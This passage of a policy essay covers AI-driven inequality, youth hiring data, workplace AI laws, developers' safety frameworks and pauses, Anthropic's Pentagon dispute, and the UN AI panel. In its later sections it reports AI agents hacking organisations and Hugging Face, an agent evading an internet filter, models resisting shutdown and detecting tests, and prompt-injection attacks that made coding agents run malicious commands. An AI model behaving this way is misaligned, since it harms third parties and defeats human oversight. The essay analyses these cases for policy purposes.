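
Bales develops a third view, that inequality makes other disasters more likely or harder to handle. The evidence on conflict depends on which kind of inequality is measured. *Ethnicity, Insurgency, and Civil War* (Fearon and Laitin, 2003) and *Greed and Grievance in Civil War* (Collier and Hoeffler, 2004) compared countries over several decades and found no clear link between income gaps among individuals and the outbreak of civil war. *Horizontal Inequalities and Ethnonationalist Civil War* (Cederman, Weidmann and Gleditsch, 2011) compared ethnic groups instead, and found that those much richer or poorer than their country's average were more likely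 to fight the state. AI therefore seems more dangerous if its gains go mainly to one region or ethnic group than if they go to programmers and shareholders everywhere.

There is also some evidence that inequality weakens the response to a crisis, though it consists of correlations from the first weeks of one pandemic. Elgar, Stefaniak and Wohl (2020), in *The trouble with trust*, studied Covid-19 deaths in 84 countries during the 30 days after each country's tenth death. More people died in countries with greater income inequality, and fewer died where the public had more confidence in state institutions. However, more people also died where citizens trusted each other more, which is hard to reconcile with the theory that inequality increases deaths by reducing trust.

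None of this research concerns inequality caused by AI, and a civil war is usually far smaller than a global catastrophe. Studies of AI don't provide the missing evidence. Luna Carmeno and colleagues found that 54% of the research on AI and well-being was conceptual, and they list AI's effect on wealth concentration among the neglected subjects. Inequality should be listed only as a possible risk factor, and there is a somewhat better case that it hampers a country's response to a crisis than that it could start a war between great powers.

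### Computing power and the gap between countries

Training a leading AI model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, and most of these chips are in the United States and China. The UN's scientific panel on AI cites estimates that the United States has 75% of the computing power among the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China has 15%, according to the news agency dpa-AFX. That leaves 10% for all other countries combined. American and Chinese companies also develop almost all the leading general-purpose models.

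*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) gives the same percentages, but estimated that its data covered only 10% to 20% of the world's capacity. Owners keep many machines secret, so the true shares could be quite different. Location also matters less than it did for factories, because a company in Nairobi can rent a computer in Virginia. But Kenya can't tax that computer's owner, and it could do little if the US government restricted access.

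In December 2025 the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) published *The Next Great Divergence*, a report on what such gaps could lead to. The title refers to the 19th century, when the industrial powers became far richer than other countries. Around 1800 most countries were poor, with life expectancy below 40 and almost no income gap between regions, according to a UNDP essay on the report, also titled *The Next Great Divergence*. The gap had been narrowing in recent decades, and UNDP fears that AI will widen it again.

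UNDP's *AI risks sparking a new era of divergence* (2025) names three areas in which AI could widen the gap between countries: economic performance, people's capabilities and government. The mechanism is similar in each. A country with reliable internet, skilled workers and good public records can put AI to use quickly, and the proceeds help it improve all three. A country without them benefits less and may still suffer harms such as fraud and lost outsourcing work. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, gave a similar warning to Capital FM, a Kenyan broadcaster, saying that people there could end up dependent on systems built without them in mind.

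Optimists reply that poor countries can skip stages of development, as many did when they adopted mobile phones without first building landlines. UNDP reports that AI reached 1.2 billion users in three years and that nearly 70% of them live in developing countries. But these countries have about 84% of the world's people, so a person there is less than half as likely to use AI as a person in a rich country. The gap is wider at the extremes, with two in three people using AI tools in some high-income economies, compared with about 5% in many low-income countries.

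The International Monetary Fund (IMF) has found a similar pattern in usage data. In *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution*, Fan and Nguyen (2026) estimate that AI saves working time worth $2.7 trillion. They found that AI has barely spread beyond a small group of professionals in developing economies, and that it spreads less easily where English is not an official language. Demand for new skills also appears to lag in emerging economies. In another IMF paper, *Bridging Skill Gaps for the Future*, Jaumotte, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that about one in ten vacancies in advanced economies lists at least one new skill, often in computing or AI, compared with about half that share in emerging economies.

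Poorer countries also supply some of the labour behind AI. Luna Carmeno and colleagues note that workers there label data and remove disturbing content, often for low pay and without secure contracts.

The divergence between countries that UNDP predicts is still a forecast. Schellekens (2025), the agency's chief economist for Asia and the Pacific, begins his slides on the report with Thomas Edison's mistaken prediction that films would replace books. Countries already differ in how much they use AI, but mobile phones started with a similar gap, which later shrank. The gap in computing power may last longer because data centres cost so much.

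### Young workers in exposed jobs

Within rich countries, the most closely watched evidence comes from American payroll records. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, followed between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month at firms that use the payroll company ADP. They sorted occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could do or help with, and compared employment by age.

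Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, the number of 22- to 25-year-olds working in the two most exposed groups fell by about 11%. In the other three groups it rose by about 10%. If the exposed jobs had kept pace, young people's employment in them would have reached 110% of its starting level. It reached 89%:

89 ÷ 110 ≈ 0.81, a shortfall of 19%

The 19% shortfall arose because firms hired fewer young workers, not because they dismissed more of them. Employment of the whole age group fell by only about 2%, and total employment in the sample grew by 6%. Experienced workers in the same occupations had no comparable shortfall. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people mostly have AI do the task for them, while employment was flat or rising where they mostly use it as an aid.

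Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe these as early indicators and do not claim to have measured AI's effect. Their own checks support this caution. The table compares the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI with the fifth least exposed, using data from firms whose records go back to 2018.

| Other differences between jobs taken into account | Employment gap, ages 22–25 (percentage points) |
|---|---|
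| None | 17.9 |
| Remote work | 15.2 |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9.1 |
| Remote work, degrees and exposure to interest rates | 8.0 |

The last estimate is too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The share of workers with a degree makes the biggest difference, but this is hard to interpret because something unrelated to AI may have hurt graduate jobs, or AI may have hurt them because it is good at what universities teach.

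Government records support the basic pattern. *You're (not) Hired*, a US Census Bureau working paper that uses data from employers across the country, estimates that early-career employment fell 12% in the most exposed combinations of industry and state over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release.

### Remote work as a rival explanation

The jobs most exposed to AI can mostly be done from home, and remote work gives firms another reason to avoid hiring beginners, who are harder to train and supervise at a distance. In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) tested both explanations for the fall in junior hiring, using data up to 2025 on 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. When they tested each factor separately, high exposure to either AI or remote work predicted a fall of around 5 percentage points in the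 junior share of new hires. The remote-work effect remained when they included both factors in the same test, but the AI effect shrank sharply and often disappeared.

The timing offers some evidence that AI did not start the fall in junior hiring. David Deming, an economist at Harvard, told OPB, an American public broadcaster, that the fall began about six months before ChatGPT's release. Temple University reports that Joshua Mask, who works there, found lower earnings among new workers in occupations suited to remote work, but no consistent harm in occupations exposed to AI.

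But remote work doesn't explain the whole gap. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues added Lambert and Schindler's measure of remote work to their comparison, the gap shrank only from 17.9 to 15.2 points. The shortfall also grew from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026, long after the big move to remote work in 2020. Lambert and Schindler also measured something different, how firms divide new hires between junior and senior people, and their data end before the latest widening.

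Unemployment figures are less alarming. Fairlie and Wu (2026), cited in Rost and Stephany's *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026), found no significant rise in unemployment among recent American graduates relative to other workers. Unemployment among young graduates rose over the past three years, but it also rose among young people without degrees, who are less likely to work in jobs exposed to AI. In *Class of 2026*, the Economic Policy Institute treats this as a sign that AI is probably not driving the weak job market.

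A hiring gap can exist while relative unemployment stays steady, because a graduate who wanted to be a programmer but now manages a shop doesn't count as unemployed. Evidence from other countries is also mixed. Rost and Stephany cite an IMF study of 110 economies in which job advertisements fell in occupations exposed to AI after ChatGPT's release, but not significantly more for junior posts than for senior ones.

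AI has probably cost some young people a first job in their chosen field, but nobody has shown how many. It has not yet caused the mass unemployment that might destabilise a country.

Rost and Stephany surveyed managers at 1,435 German firms, who expected AI to reduce their hiring over the next two years, especially of beginners. In an experiment, managers who read about complex work were 0.54 points less willing, on a five-point scale, to use AI instead of hiring a beginner than managers who read about routine work. They also attached slightly more importance to human oversight. But if firms give routine tasks to AI, fewer people may gain the experience needed to oversee it later.

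### Where AI narrows the gaps

AI can also help weaker workers catch up. *Artificial Intelligence in Finance and the Early-Career Skills Shift* (2026) cites a large field study of customer-support staff in which an AI assistant raised productivity on average, and much more for novices. The assistant apparently passed on the habits of the best staff. In an experiment by Noy and Zhang (2023), ChatGPT improved the work of weaker writers most.

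AI doesn't narrow the gap between workers in every kind of work. Otis and colleagues gave Kenyan entrepreneurs an AI business adviser over WhatsApp. Those whose businesses had been doing well earned more with it, while those who had been struggling did worse. Unlike a support agent, who can copy a good answer, a shopkeeper has to judge which of several plausible suggestions suits the shop.

Even where AI narrows the gap between colleagues, it may widen the gap between workers and owners. Suppose a company employs ten support agents at $40,000 a year each, and an AI assistant that costs $20,000 a year lets eight of them handle all the calls. The eight may become more equal in skill, but the company's wage bill falls by $80,000 and its profit rises by $60,000. If competition forces the company to cut prices, customers get some of that money. Most studies in Luna Carmeno and colleagues' review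 predict that AI will shift income from labour to capital.

### Dismissals by software

Human oversight can help when AI contributes to a decision about a particular person. On 30 September 2026, for example, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 947, the No Robo Bosses Act. From July 2027, it bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone.

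The law requires more of the reviewer than the Dutch tax office did. If an employer relies "primarily" on the software, a person must corroborate the result with the underlying information or other evidence, such as personnel files or interviews, according to the National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*. If the reviewer can't corroborate the result, the employer may not use it. The employer must also give the employee written notice, and the employee can ask for a description of the data about them that the system used.

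Unions sponsored the bill, and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it because of compliance costs and possible penalties, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). Bloomberg Law reports that Newsom had vetoed an earlier version in 2025 as overly broad. That version would also have covered hiring, promotion and independent contractors. Employers may try to avoid the new law's duties by claiming that a score was only one of several factors. The state labour commissioner, the attorney general and local prosecutors will enforce the law, but enforcement will start late. In an OECD survey cited by ITPro, 90% of American managers already had at least one tool that automates part of management.

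The law's biggest omission is hiring, where young workers seem to be losing ground. It also doesn't stop a manager from dismissing a whole team because AI does its work more cheaply. From January 2027, a companion law, Senate Bill 951, requires firms to disclose such cases in their mass layoff notices and to state which functions they are automating. The notices won't save jobs or cover the people whom firms never hired, but they may give researchers better evidence of how AI affects employment.

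### Consultation, wage insurance and taxes

Consulting workers can improve oversight and help them share in the gains from AI. Staff often know where a system makes mistakes, and their representatives can bargain over retraining or a share of the savings. Since 2021, German works councils, which employees elect to represent them, have had the right to bring in an expert when they assess their employer's use of AI. The EU's AI Act requires employers to inform workers' representatives before using a high-risk system, but the Digital Omnibus postponed this along with the other duties.

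Wage insurance covers part of the loss when a displaced worker takes a lower-paid job. If someone's salary falls from $50,000 to $42,000, a scheme that pays half the difference provides $4,000 a year. The United States ran such a scheme for workers over 50 who had lost jobs to foreign competition, until it lapsed in 2022. Hyman, Kovak and Leive found that eligible workers returned to work sooner and that the scheme paid for itself. A version for workers displaced by AI would need a new law and would do little for new graduates, who have no previous salary to insure.

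Taxes on capital could reach gains that neither of these measures touches. In *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (2020), Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo estimated that the United States taxed labour at 25% or more but software and equipment at about 5%. A firm might therefore automate a job even when the machine is no better than the worker. Equalising the rates would remove that incentive without officials having to define AI, as they would for a special AI tax. Such a tax could also discourage useful tools along with those that merely replace staff.

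International taxation is harder. More than 130 countries agreed in 2021 on a minimum tax of 15% on large multinationals' profits, and many have brought it into force. In January 2026 they agreed to exempt groups with American parent companies from its main cross-border charges. AI profits are concentrated in American companies, so the exemption weakens the most developed tool for taxing them. A poor country whose citizens use an American chatbot may collect very little tax from the company that runs it.

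### Money and computing for poorer countries

The Daily Tribune, a Philippine newspaper, reports that UNDP wants governments and companies to invest in internet connections, skills and computing that does little environmental harm, and to cooperate on open models, which anyone can download. A country that uses open models doesn't have to pay to train its own, but it still needs chips and electricity to run them.

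In 2024 the UN's members asked the secretary-general, António Guterres, for ways to finance AI skills and equipment in developing countries through voluntary contributions. He proposed a global fund and in February 2026 set a target of $3 billion. That is about a thousandth of Fan and Nguyen's estimate of the value of the time AI saves, and donors don't have to contribute. National schemes have moved faster. India's government subsidises access to tens of thousands of AI chips for researchers and start-ups, which shows that shared computing is practical for a large country with an established technology industry. A small, poor country would probably have to share a computing centre with its neighbours or rent capacity abroad.

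More computing power alone would not close the gap in AI use. Translated data may help more where most people speak a language that AI handles badly, and a reliable grid may help more where a clinic loses power every afternoon.

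## Ethical principles and company promises

In UNESCO's *Recommendation on the ethics of artificial intelligence* (2021), governments agreed that the most technologically advanced countries should help the least advanced to share in the benefits of AI. All 193 member states of UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, adopted these principles, according to UNESCO New Zealand's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence Recommendation*. The recommendation is not a treaty, and nobody can penalise a state for ignoring it. The United States, home to most of the leading AI developers, was not a member at the time. It rejoined in 2023 and has announced that it will leave again at the end of 2026.

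### What UNESCO asks of governments

The Recommendation's ten principles include sustainability, fairness and human oversight. It also describes what governments should do in particular areas of policy.

- **Environment:** Governments and companies should assess AI's carbon footprint, energy use and demand for raw materials, and favour methods that need less energy. They should not use AI at all where it would do disproportionate environmental harm.
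- **Inequality:** Governments should widen access to AI, study its effects on jobs and help workers at risk to retrain.
- **Human oversight:** A person or legal entity should always be responsible for what an AI system does. As a rule, people should not hand over life-and-death decisions to it.

These principles cover much of the harm described in the earlier cases, but they don't settle the hard decisions. For example, a developer could argue that a gas-powered data centre's emissions are proportionate to the medical research it makes possible, and the neighbours could cite the same principle to argue that they are not.

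Member states report to UNESCO every four years on what they have done. But they write these reports themselves, and can fill them with new strategies and committees without showing that any AI system has changed. Dozens of countries have also used UNESCO's readiness assessment, which examines a country's laws, skills and infrastructure. The assessment may help a government with few specialists find gaps before a scandal exposes them.

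### Whether a code changes what people do

By 2019 at least 84 initiatives had published ethical principles for AI. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, observed that they had settled on much the same ideas as medical ethics, and gave four reasons why these might work less well for AI:

1. Doctors share the aim of helping the patient and have a legal duty to put the patient's interests first. AI developers answer to shareholders, and the people whom their systems judge are often not even their customers.
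2. Medicine has a long tradition of defining what a good doctor does. AI developers come from many disciplines and have no comparable tradition.
3. Hospitals have ethics committees and established procedures for applying principles to daily work. AI companies have few proven methods for this.
4. A negligent doctor can lose the right to practise. A programmer whose professional association expels them can carry on programming.

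He also warns that agreement on a word can hide disagreement about what to do. For example, two benefit offices might both promise fairness, but one checks all claimants equally often while the other concentrates on those its software rates as most likely to have made a mistake. Both could say they had kept their promise.

McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested whether a code of ethics affects software developers' decisions. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large professional body, had just updated its code for the first time since 1992. The researchers gave 63 students and 105 professional developers 11 short scenarios that each posed an ethical problem. They told some participants to consider the code, compared their answers with those of a control group, and found no effect.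 According to NC State (2018), Murphy-Hill still thought the code worth maintaining but said the profession now had to find out what would promote ethical behaviour.

Participants who knew of a news story about an unethical practice were less likely to say they would do the same, although Never Work in Theory (2022) notes that this comparison used a very small sample. If the result holds up, teaching programmers about Robodebt might do more good than giving them a list of principles.

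Participants in the experiment said what they would do in an invented situation, with no pressure from a manager or deadline, and a study of 168 people could miss a small effect. A code might also help in ways that a questionnaire can't detect, for instance by giving an employee who objects to a project something to cite. However, Mittelstadt points to a meta-analysis of research on professional behaviour in which, similarly, the mere existence of a code had no discernible effect on unethical conduct. Codes made a difference only when organisations built them into their culture and enforced them.

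### How a principle became a law

Principles can be useful even if nobody follows them at first, because lawmakers may later make them binding. Mittelstadt accepts that AI ethics would be a success if it led to regulation with clear duties towards the people affected.

Europe has partly turned the ethical principle of human oversight into law. In 2019 an expert group advising the European Commission published voluntary guidelines whose first requirement was "human agency and oversight". Five years later, Article 14 of the AI Act made human oversight a legal duty for the makers of high-risk systems, and the Act's preamble refers to the guidelines. The EU has since postponed the duty, so at least eight years will pass between the guidelines' publication and the duty's enforcement.

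Voluntary principles can also delay a law, since they give politicians a reason to wait. The European example shows only that they don't always cause a delay.

### What the developers' safety frameworks cover

Since 2023 the leading AI developers have published safety frameworks, which are more specific than ethical principles. A safety framework names the dangerous abilities a company tests its models for and the precautions it will take if it finds them. For example, a company might test whether a model can guide a novice through making a biological weapon and, if it can, tighten security before release.

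| Framework | Dangers with their own thresholds | Nuclear escalation | Emissions | Inequality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy (version 3, 2026) | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by a model, automated research | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (version 2, 2025) | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI that improves itself | Absent; help with nuclear weapons is a research topic without a threshold | Absent | Absent |
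| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework (version 3, 2025) | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, automated AI research, models that evade control | Absent; covers only help with making weapons | Absent | Absent |

OpenAI's framework explains some of the gaps, because OpenAI tracks a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or impossible to remedy. A risk amplifier will often fail the newness test, because the danger it worsens already exists. Emissions are also gradual, and governments can reverse much of the inequality that AI causes.

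It is defensible to leave out emissions, because they depend on the power supply, but harder to justify leaving out nuclear escalation. In Payne's war games, GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons far more readily under a deadline. A developer could run such tests before selling a model to a military, and refuse the sale or limit the model's use if the model did badly.

Companies address some of the missing dangers elsewhere. Several have made separate climate pledges, but their emissions have since grown beyond what they pledged. Some use their contracts to restrict military use of their AI.

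### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training more powerful models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Version 3, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The company argued that if it paused alone, less careful developers would set the pace. It promised instead to publish regular risk reports and a list of safety goals.

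The argument may well be right, since the world would be no safer if Anthropic paused and its customers moved to a less careful rival. But under the new condition, Anthropic is least likely to pause when the race is close, which is when the pressure to cut corners is greatest. The original pledge was valuable because it did not depend on what competitors did, and Anthropic withdrew it before the pledge had ever stopped a model.

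Anthropic still paused some of its work in August 2026. After its models had broken into real organisations during tests, it halted external hacking evaluations and stopped some higher-risk training for several weeks.

### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI paused work on a larger scale. On 18 August 2026, four weeks after it traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents, it announced that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. This was the reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, that prepared models for release. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Six days later it began releasing its new model, GPT-6 Astra.

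On 20 September an agent in a training run got around a filter on its internet access and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run. By 25 September it had said it would pause all other training and testing of its most capable models, along with any work in which those models used tools. The Press Trust of India linked the wider pause to the chatbot incident, while the Associated Press linked it to earlier cases in which agents had probed US government websites.

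OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its set limits in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

These decisions delayed OpenAI in a close race, which is hard to explain if company promises are only publicity. The best explanation is probably that OpenAI stood to suffer from the harm itself. A company whose agents hack strangers risks lawsuits, investigations and the loss of customers. It faces no such penalty for a rise in world temperature or a graduate who never gets a first job. The pauses are therefore good evidence that companies will act on accidents that others can trace to them, but not that they will limit emissions or inequality.

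OpenAI also decided for itself when it was safe to resume its largest training run, which it restarted about three weeks before the September incident. It is unclear whether that run was involved, but the August safeguards did not contain every agent.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

On the day Anthropic's weaker pause policy took effect, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended another of the company's limits in a meeting with Pete Hegseth, the US defense secretary. The Defense Department had been using Anthropic's model Claude since March 2025, and that September it asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop every restriction except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to its court petition as described in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

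Hegseth gave the company until 27 February 2026 to accept the broader wording, and it refused a day early. In a public statement, Amodei argued that current AI was not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in either banned use but would not let a company dictate how it made decisions. The disagreement was therefore more about who sets the limits than about any planned operation.

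On 3 March Hegseth determined that Claude was a "supply chain risk". Three days later the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the court's opinion. Contractors also had to stop using Claude in their work for the department. Anthropic challenged the decision in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two laws.

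| | Federal court in California | Appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the label | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
| Ruling | August 2026, for Anthropic | 25 September 2026, for the department, by 2 to 1 |
| Main reason | The department had punished Anthropic for its speech | Limits built into Claude could make it unreliable for military work |
| Latest known position | Ruling in effect in late September | Request for a rehearing pending in late November |

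The Washington majority accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions" but held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports. The majority thought the department could reasonably fear Anthropic would alter Claude to block tasks the military considered necessary. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

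On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raised no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse expects the full court to take the case, because since 2018 it has reversed three major panel rulings that favoured the executive (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

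Anthropic kept this promise even though it was costly. It could afford to lose its Pentagon contract, worth at most $200 million, but the label also threatened its business with every defence contractor. Yet the promise protected few people from the uses it prohibited. Within days of Anthropic's refusal, OpenAI agreed to supply models for the Pentagon's classified networks, saying its agreement contained similar limits. A government that dislikes one company's conditions can look for a more compliant supplier and, if the Washington ruling stands, also penalise the company that set them.

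The Pentagon's position is defensible because voters can remove a government but not the head of an AI company, and an army cannot easily make plans that depend on software its maker might restrict. Ideally, Congress would set the limits on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Until it does, a supplier's contract may be one of the few outside checks on how the military uses AI.

### The White House accord

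On 29 September 2026, four days after the Washington ruling, Amodei joined Trump at the White House to sign the Accord on Super Intelligence. The other signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. The one-page text commits each company to four steps:

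1. Monitor its models during training and use, especially for cyber, biological and chemical threats, and make sure that they do not hack into other systems.
2. Give an internal team the power to check that these controls work.
3. Have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess them.
4. Appoint an independent committee of the board to oversee the work and see that the company fixes any problems.

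The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the companies choose their own auditors, who have no common test to apply. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as an invitation for the companies to press ahead and police themselves. The accord does not mention nuclear command, emissions or jobs.

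The 2026 accord publicly records what the companies consider reasonable, which would make it awkward for them to call similar legal duties impossible. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reports that the signatories even acknowledged that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". But in 2023 Joe Biden also announced voluntary commitments from seven companies, including outside testing of their models, and promised to pursue legislation, according to the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*. Congress passed no such law. Amazon and Microsoft signed in 2023 but not in 2026, although Amazon's founder and Microsoft's chief executive attended the 2026 ceremony.

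### Illinois makes the promises enforceable

Illinois had already gone further than the accord. On 6 July 2026, Governor JB Pritzker signed a law requiring the largest developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 1 January 2028. California and New York have similar laws, but Illinois was the first state to require annual audits, according to the National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026). The main duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ calculations.

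The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* turns a voluntary promise into a legal duty by requiring these companies to publish a safety framework and comply with it. An auditor with no financial interest in the company may see unredacted documents and must report any material departures from the rules. The company then publishes the report, with sensitive parts removed. If the company breaks its framework, the attorney general can seek a fine of up to $1 million, or up to $3 million for a later violation.

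Anthropic supported the law. TechNet, an industry group, objected that private auditors would have to make highly subjective judgements, as WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) reports. The objection has some force, because an auditor can easily check whether a company ran a promised test but would find it much harder to judge whether the test was good enough.

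The law's larger weakness is that a company may rewrite its framework whenever it likes, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law would not have stopped Anthropic from dropping its pledge to pause. The fines are also small, since even $3 million is at most 0.6% of the annual revenue of any company that has to publish a framework.

The law also does not cover most of the dangers in these cases. It applies to incidents in which a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, by helping to make a weapon, acting without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack or serious crime, or escaping control. It exempts lawful federal government activity, so a military warning system that misread a radar signal would probably not be covered. Nor does it cover emissions and lost wages, because they do not result from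 a single incident of this kind.

### Speed and reversibility

OpenAI announced its second pause within five days of the incident on 20 September. Illinois's audits will begin in 2028, almost 18 months after the governor signed the law. No legislature could have acted as quickly as OpenAI, and when an agent is already loose on the internet, a company that can stop it immediately is more useful than a later audit.

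But a company that can start a pause on its own can also end it. Anthropic removed its pledge by publishing a new document, without needing anyone else's consent. Laws are reversible too, but the EU postponed Article 14 only after about eight months of public debate in which opponents could make their case.

Voluntary action is therefore most useful in emergencies, when a company can see the danger and has its own reasons to stop it. It offers little protection against harms that build up over decades, because a company would have to keep its promise through many changes in leadership and market conditions. Legislators could make company promises more durable without writing every technical rule. Illinois, for example, could require developers to announce any weakening of a safety framework several months before it takes effect, and have the independent auditor assess the change first.

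## The United Nations panel and dialogue on AI

The United Nations has started modestly, with a panel of 40 experts who summarise existing research on AI and a yearly meeting of governments called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. No international body has the power to read a large AI developer's confidential safety documents, as an auditor in Illinois will from 2028.

### Thirty-two months to a first report

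UN Secretary-General António Guterres appointed an advisory body on AI in October 2023. Its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, recommended a scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue. Governments committed to both in September 2024 in the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital technology. They negotiated the details for 11 months, and the General Assembly adopted the founding resolution on 26 August 2025 (Digital Policy Alert, *UN General Assembly adopted resolution on establishment of Independent International Scientific Panel*).

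| Step | Date | Months since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Guterres appoints the advisory body | 26 October 2023 | |
| Governments adopt the Global Digital Compact | 22 September 2024 | 11 |
| General Assembly founds the panel and the dialogue | 26 August 2025 | 11 |
| General Assembly appoints the panel's members | 12 February 2026 | 5½ |
| The panel first meets | 3 March 2026 | Less than 1 |
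| The panel publishes its preliminary report | 1 July 2026 | 4 |
| First Global Dialogue, in Geneva | 6–7 July 2026 | Less than 1 |
| Second Global Dialogue, in New York, informed by the panel's next annual report | May 2027 | 10 |

It took 22 months to get from the advisory body to a founding resolution, whereas the experts wrote their first report in four.

The EU's delegate welcomed the consensus on the founding resolution, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. The consensus ended less than six months later, in February 2026, when the United States demanded a recorded vote on the panel's membership. The United States lost by 117 to 2, with only Paraguay on its side (Broadband Breakfast's *UN Approves Scientific Panel on Impact of AI, U.S. Votes 'No'* (2026)). Russia, China and America's European allies voted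 in favour. The American delegate called the panel and the dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the UN's record. She also said her country would not cede authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian governments might influence, and criticised the selection of members as opaque, according to the Egyptian newspaper Shorouk.

### Who sits on the panel and what they may not do

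More than 2,600 people were candidates for the 40 seats, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. Three UN bodies, including UNESCO, reviewed them before the Assembly voted on Guterres's list. The members serve for three years and come from 37 countries, with two each from China, Germany and the United States. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

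Members serve in a personal capacity and promise not to take instructions from any government. Their independence from companies is less clear, since four of the 40 have their main job at a big American technology company, as Tony Oweke points out in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Such companies have much of the expertise, so a panel without their staff would know less about the systems it assesses. Oweke negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, which wanted governments to have some say in guiding the panel, but richer countries refused to allow any.

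The panel publishes an annual summary of existing research and can add shorter briefs on particular subjects. It can describe evidence that is relevant to a policy, but it is not allowed to recommend policies. It cannot regulate anyone or require a company to hand over data.

The founding resolution also bars the panel from considering military uses of AI. The panel therefore cannot examine nuclear command, advice to leaders in a crisis or autonomous weapons, which are the risk amplifiers that could kill the most people in the shortest time. For example, it could review how often doctors defer to a faulty diagnostic program, but could not discuss what this implies for officers at a warning centre.

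### What the preliminary report found

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) warns most clearly about agents. Developers lack reliable methods for controlling highly autonomous systems, and nobody can guarantee that an agent will follow its instructions. In laboratory tests, some systems broke safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Models are also getting better at recognising when they are being tested, so a good result may not show how they will behave after release. Ten days after the panel published these findings, OpenAI's agents began breaking into Hugging Face, which suggests that the risk extends beyond the laboratory.

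The panel largely agrees with Green about human oversight. It writes that a human reviewer at the end of a process, or at every step, "does not automatically improve outcomes". It would assign people to uncertain cases, ethical judgements and work that software cannot yet verify. It also finds that nobody has turned human oversight into a measurable requirement, which is the difficulty facing companies that must comply with Article 14 of the EU's AI Act.

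The security findings show how the same ability can help both attackers and defenders. With help from advanced models, Firefox's developers fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025. An attacker with the same models could have found many of those bugs first. AI agents are also targets. In one set of tests, attackers hid instructions in documents and code that AI coding agents read, and the highest reported success rate for getting the agents to run malicious commands was 84%.

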